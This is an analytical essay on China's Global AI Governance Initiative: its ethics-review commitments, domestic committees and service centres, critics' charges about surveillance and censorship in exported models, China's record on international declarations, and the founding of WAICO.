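Three expert reviews in six months is a low target for places with a large AI industry, which suggests that expert re-review of AI was still rare two and a half years after the rules that introduced it took effect. But local authorities had begun preparing for it by 2024, when Zhou and colleagues reported that Sichuan was recruiting a pool of ethics experts and that Beijing, Shanghai and several other places had started similar work.

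Public information about the results of ethics reviews is scarce. At a press conference on 26 August, the industry ministry said that it was organising ethics reviews and services in several cities. The Beijing News report on the conference, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), has no figures for committees registered, projects refused or organisations punished. Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether committees ever stop a project that their employer wants.

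New ethics institutions are easier to find than ethics decisions. The social networking company Soul set up an AI ethics committee in June 2026, according to The Paper's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences unveiled an academic ethics review committee in July, as Xinhua reported in *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). The academy had co-issued the 2023 Review Measures, which include rules on such committees, almost three years earlier, though it may have had other arrangements before July. In November a national society for science and technology ethics opened in Shanghai, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions called for one, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

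Service centres matter most to small companies. In its explanation, the industry ministry acknowledges that companies lack standards and technical tools for ethics work, and promises small firms more support and lower compliance costs. This is sensible, because a start-up with twenty employees can hardly staff a seven-member committee with experts in AI, ethics and law. But the centres have been slow to appear. In August 2026 a research institute under the ministry was still preparing to open one, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The rules do not specify who pays for the centres' reviews. If clients pay, a centre that often refuses projects could lose business.

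Institutions may find it harder to provide qualified reviewers than offices. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026) that ethics committees varied widely in ability, and that institutions without the right specialists should at least hire independent advisers. Liu was talking about medicine, where committees have the most experience. Some researchers hope software can help. In July 2026, Fudan University presented a new version of its AI system for ethics review in *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026).

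## How commentators judged consistency and credibility

Commentators outside China have written very little about ethics committees or expert re-review. Most judge the Initiative as a whole, usually as a move in China's rivalry with the United States, and give the ethics point at most a sentence. The foreign critics discussed here do not mention the Reform Commission. Their arguments still matter for the ethics commitments, because a government that ignores its other principles may well ignore these.

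### Why China launched the Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang called the timing "striking" and thought it would help China shape the debate. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, was also about to resume its talks on AI. In August 2023 Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries, a bloc of emerging economies. Huang saw the study group as an alternative to such Western efforts.

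The dates are consistent with Huang's explanation, but also with a more ordinary one. Xi spoke at a summit for China's infrastructure partners, where one would expect a proposal aimed at developing countries, regardless of Britain's plans.

Huang's evidence on export controls is better because it comes from the text. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. Huang found the same complaint in the position paper of November 2022 and in Ambassador Zhang's speech to the Security Council in July 2023. Earlier statements had asked for rules suited to each country's conditions, but the Initiative gave national sovereignty more prominence by making it a separate principle. Huang also noted that China wanted any international institution to come from the UN, where developing countries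 have more influence than in the G7.

The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference*, published in November 2023, gave a similar account of China's priorities. It described the Initiative as "more a collection of vague proposals than concrete policy recommendations", which is true of the ethics point. It also linked the Initiative's language on sovereignty to China's claim that it has the right to censor its own internet.

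Western governments also allow for national differences. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the British summit, allows approaches to vary according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", as The Diplomat pointed out. China's insistence on national conditions is therefore less unusual than it sounds, although few of the other signatories censor as much as China does.

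These arguments are convincing about the points on trade and sovereignty. They explain much less about the ethics point, which would not help China get more chips. China had been planning a national ethics system since 2019, and it could want both chips and ethics review.

### Whether China moved away from ethics

Huang also argued that the Initiative moved "away from both safety and ethics language" towards more practical concerns. Taken literally, the claim about ethics is wrong, because the whole eighth point is about ethics and the seventh is about fairness and discrimination.

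It is more plausible as a claim about emphasis. The position paper was entirely about ethics, whereas ethics is one of eleven subjects in the Initiative. China kept the paper's core demands but dropped some of the more ambitious ones.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Huang observed that the official English version used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety". Both words translate the Chinese *anquan*, so the change may reflect only a translator's preference. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 used "safety" again, calling for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The phrase is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI.

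### Surveillance and the treatment of minorities

The most serious charge is that China's own use of AI contradicts what it tells other countries. Huang cited UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Huang wrote that China had signed a pledge that would have banned its own practices.

This criticism overstates the legal position, since UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation together and it does not bind them. But the charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, because China supported a principle against mass surveillance while running one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems.

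The Initiative contains no such principle. In its sixth point, China supports privacy but opposes only the theft, leaking and other *illegal* collection or use of personal information, which does not rule out police collection that Chinese law allows. Critics can therefore more easily accuse China of disregarding UNESCO's text than of breaking the Initiative.

On discrimination, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argued in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China uses algorithms extensively to police and control minority communities. Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, contrasted this with China's May 2024 joint statement with France and a July 2025 BRICS declaration on respect for ethnic diversity that China had joined.

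The Initiative itself is a better standard than either. Its seventh point asks countries to avoid bias and discrimination against particular ethnic groups and beliefs, from data collection to the use of the finished product. A system that singles out people for police attention because they belong to a minority would violate this point on any ordinary reading. It would also be hard to reconcile with the ethics point's promise to protect groups' rights.

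Wang bases the most recent part of the charge on a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its funding from the Australian government. The institute found that China was using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance at home and abroad. Wang gives this conclusion without the underlying evidence, so the article adds nothing to the institute's research on this point. The broader charge doesn't depend on that one report. China's domestic ethics rules would do little to prevent such uses, since they put no clear duty on the police.

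### Political controls inside exported models

Wang also argued that Chinese AI models spread censorship abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion. Developers have to filter training data and their models' answers to comply, and the filtering may remain when a foreign company adapts such a model.

Wang drew on several outside tests:

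- NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in July 2025 on how Chinese models handle subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Wang cited it as evidence that they refuse, evade or repeat official positions.
- The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a Ugandan chatbot that local developers had made from Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government.
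- The same group found that some companies using a DeepSeek model outside China had tried to remove its political bias, not always successfully. Others had not tried.

The Ugandan case is ambiguous because a rule about Chinese politics doesn't obviously explain why a chatbot would be lenient toward Uganda's government. The model may have learned to be cautious about governments in general, or the local developers may have contributed to the leniency.

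These findings are relevant to the Initiative's second point, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs. China could reply that foreign developers chose these models freely and that nobody aimed them at Ugandan politics. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of interference but a weaker one against the charge of manipulating opinion, since the Chinese government requires the filters in order to influence what people read.

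Chinese scholars have a different complaint about bias. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao and colleagues (2026) argued that the leading models learn mainly from English and a few other Western languages. Only some 1,500 of about 7,000 languages have enough digital text for training, so the models often misunderstand life in developing countries. This is a real problem, and fixing it would serve the Initiative's point on fairness. However, a shortage of text in languages such as Hausa or Quechua is a different source of bias from a legal duty to avoid the subject of Tiananmen.

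### The rights that are missing

Wang criticised China's proposals for making no commitments on freedom of expression or access to information. The Initiative's text supports this criticism, since it lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values but gives nobody a right to publish, obtain information or challenge a decision made by AI.

The initiative's preamble invites companies and citizens to take part, and its ninth point supports participation by multiple stakeholders, so the related criticism that China pays little attention to anyone except governments needs qualifying. But neither passage gives these groups a defined role or a procedure for being heard.

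Lu, the Shanghai scholar who went through the ethics point almost clause by clause, defended the Initiative's approach to rights. He traced its "people-centered" principle to an old Chinese idea that the state should serve the people, and wrote that it also absorbed Western discussion of human rights. In his reading, developers must protect individual rights as well as the common good. This reading is generous, because the ethics point covers only groups and he mostly added the part about individual rights himself.

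### Declarations that China did and did not join

Wang argued that China is often reluctant to endorse commitments that others have negotiated outside its preferred forums, but its record is more mixed than that.

| Text | What China did | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | Adopted it with other members | Not binding |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Britain hosted the summit; the text covers ethics and accountability |
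| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Did not sign | China was not eligible to sign |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | Declined to endorse | Dozens of other countries backed it |
| Declaration on military AI, Spain, 2026 | Declined to endorse | The United States declined too |

Wang is right that China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention, but this does not show that China refused, and it should not count against China. The Council is a European human rights organisation. When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, only the Council's members, the European Union and the outside states that had helped negotiate it could sign, and China was in none of these groups. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share "the same values", so China might have had trouble joining even if it had wanted to.

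The military declarations are better evidence. Both came from a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the 2024 blueprint dealt specifically with ethical and human-centred use. The Initiative's third point asks all countries, "especially" the major powers, to be prudent and responsible about military AI. China broke no promise by not joining the declarations, but it passed up an obvious chance to say what prudence would involve. The 2026 refusal is weaker evidence about China in particular, because the United States also declined to join, and major military powers' reluctance to accept constraints explains the refusal at least as well as Chinese hypocrisy does.

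### Whether China is willing to cooperate

MIRI reads China's record much more favourably. Its July 2026 memo collects statements since 2017 that MIRI considers signs that China is willing to work with other countries. For example, Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he called for better measures against loss of control. The memo also quotes the Initiative, but only on technology for governing AI and on an international institution, not on ethics.

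Consistent statements over nine years have some value because foreign negotiators can hold China to them. The agreement on nuclear weapons is more useful than most because it concerns a specific use and another government made the same commitment. But the memo is a collection of quotations and includes no test of whether China's conduct matched them. It also mixes statements by officials with those by scientists such as Zeng Yi, whose warnings about human extinction go well beyond government policy. MIRI wants an international agreement on AI, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs.

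Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, is also positive. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao (2026) calls the Initiative the "normative foundation" and describes the 2025 Action Plan as the start of practical cooperation. Xiao adds that governance succeeds when countries build institutions that can carry out their declarations. The ethics point does poorly by this sensible standard, because the Initiative created no institution to help countries set up ethics review.

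Other Chinese defenders treat flexibility as a strength. Lu wrote that the Initiative sets only a minimum and lets countries adjust it to their own needs, which could help to break the deadlock over global rules. He contrasted this with Western partnerships that he considered exclusive. Lang (2024), in *Preventing risks is the main goal of global AI governance*, wrote that the Initiative is meant to prevent two kinds of risk, ethical and security. Lang regarded each country's AI policy as a sovereign matter, yet thought effective global governance required a common standard. The Initiative clearly provides for national sovereignty, but it's hard to see where a common standard on ethics would come from.

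Quan (2024), who supports the Initiative, argued in *Global AI Governance Initiative Contributes Chinese Solutions to Digital Equity* that governance cannot go very far without tools for verification, such as ways to certify, explain and audit algorithms. Quan wanted more precise rules and mechanisms so that ethical concerns would receive an answer. Quan thus came close to identifying the Initiative's main weakness, which is that its ethics point calls for such answers but includes no means of verification.

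Yao and colleagues also want to move from ethical principles to the engineering questions of how to measure a system, how to supervise it and who is responsible for it. Jiang Xiaojuan made a similar complaint about missing criteria in China's domestic rules. But Yao and colleagues think a uniform, high-standard global framework is unrealistic in the short term, and would let countries differ over privacy and the effects of AI on jobs. They may be right about what is achievable, but leaving privacy to national preference would make the Initiative's ethics commitments even harder to enforce.

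### How much support China has found

Developing countries are the Initiative's main audience, and in May 2026 they did not seem fully persuaded. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) found that they had not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI or backed its proposed new organisation. They bought Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars, but many also saw value in human rights safeguards. Basu expected them to keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States at once.

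Other countries had already shown some support for particular projects. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI by consensus, and China and Zambia chaired a group of eighty countries and UN bodies on building AI capacity. Basu also thought that American withdrawal from international work on digital rights had given China an opening.

Part of Basu's assessment was soon outdated. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania,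 signed at the end of July.

*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, suggested that security concerns and other alignments might explain why India stayed out, and expressed concern that the country would lose influence as a result. Objections to China's ethics record do not seem to have been the reason.

The signatures show that dozens of governments want what WAICO offers, but Basu was asking a somewhat different question. A government can join to get training and cheap technology without accepting China's views on sovereignty, let alone setting up ethics review.

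### Whether later proposals kept ethics review

Chinese premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, together with the proposal for WAICO. Basu lists safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development among its main subjects, while Xiao emphasises capacity building, technical exchanges, standards and training. Wang notes that the plan supports privacy and data security but omits freedom of expression.

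None of the three mentions ethics review or accountability mechanisms as part of the plan, although they disagree about almost everything else. The plan is long and may still refer to ethics in places, but neither its supporters nor its critics say it renews the demand for ethics review. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 had at least repeated that demand in a softer form.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

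The organisation's priorities are mostly about development. Xinhua listed three of them on 19 July:

- helping developing countries to build AI capacity, through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that have technology with those that need it, and encouraging open-source projects
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance, including its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation

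Xinhua also reported that membership in WAICO would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. By that description, a government could join without setting up an ethics committee. WAICO might still discuss ethics review, since its members plan to exchange policies and best practices, and China could offer its own rules as an example.

No one will be able to judge the results for some time. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decided to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The spokesperson said the organisation was still in preparation and that China would work to get it running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.
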